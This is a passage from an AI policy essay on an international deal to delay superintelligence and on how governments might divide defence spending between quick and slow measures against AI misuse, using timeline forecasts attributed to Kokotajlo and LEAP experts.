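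Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, objects that the plan would pile up "dry tinder". Companies would keep adding computing power while the deal stopped them from using it for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, they could redirect all of it at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without a deal. The project has suggested a variant that mainly limits computing power rather than research methods, which would leave less to redirect and be easier to enforce.

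A more serious difficulty for misuse is that Plan A delays superintelligence, when an AI as good as a top virologist or hacker would be dangerous enough in a criminal's hands. A reader's comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the scenario's late 2030s as a period when AI has paused at about the level of top human experts. Dozens of companies could have such systems by then, and the methods for making them would be public. The adaptation buffer might therefore shrink even as superintelligence moved further away. Strict security and limits on access could prevent some of this, but they would have to work at many companies in many countries.

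Plan A could still help, because it would give governments several years to build defences with the aid of expert-level AI. Any such deal would need verification, which is a reason to begin research on it now. But governments should not assume in their own plans that they will get the extra ten years.

### Dividing the effort

The same forecasts can help a government divide its money between measures that are ready within two years and measures that need ten. If work starts in January 2027, the quick measures will be ready by January 2029 and the slow ones in January 2037. We assume for now that widespread misuse begins when AGI arrives.

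On Kokotajlo's figures, the quick measures have a 72% chance of being ready in time and the slow ones 24%. A slow measure would have to prevent three times as much harm per pound to be the better choice. On LEAP's figures, the chances are about 97% and 83%, so a slow measure would have to prevent about 1.2 times as much.

Few governments would put everything into one kind of measure, because the first pounds spent on each usually do the most good. Suppose that, for each kind, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of protection. The last pound spent on each kind then does equal good if the government gives each a share of the budget proportional to its value multiplied by its chance of being ready in time. The table shows the share for slow measures.

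| Forecast | Both kinds equally valuable | Slow measures twice as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 25% | 40% |
| Equal weight on both forecasts | 39% | 56% |
| LEAP experts | 46% | 63% |

The median dates behind these forecasts are about twenty years apart, but neither forecast supports spending nothing, or nearly everything, on slow measures. A government that cannot decide which forecast to believe could put about two-fifths of the money into slow measures without being badly wrong in either case.

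That result depends on the first pounds doing the most good. If every pound did as much good as the one before, a government should put everything into whichever kind had the higher expected value. Splitting the money also works poorly where a half-finished measure is useless, as with a treaty that nobody ratifies. A government should then check that it can afford to finish the measure before giving it a share.

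A lag between AGI and misuse changes the split only slightly, because it gives both quick and slow measures more time. With a four-year lag, Kokotajlo's figures imply a 100% chance that the quick measures are ready in time and a 37% chance for the slow ones, but the slow measures' share rises only from 25% to 27%. It matters more how useful a measure would be if AGI came early or never came. Cleaner air prevents ordinary infections as soon as the fans are running, so it deserves a larger share than its chance of being ready before AGI would suggest. A stockpile against one particular weapon deserves a smaller share than its chance would suggest.

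The slow share of the money should go first to work that later AI could not speed up, such as public consultation, site permits, staff training and talks with other countries. Research that AI may soon do better can wait, unless the work that can't be sped up depends on it. For example, a government could buy the land and train the first staff for a laboratory network by 2029, then decide whether to build the rest.

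The split will need revising over time. If AI has not matched top experts by January 2029, the chance that it does so only after January 2037 would rise from 24% to 33%, based on Kokotajlo's figures.
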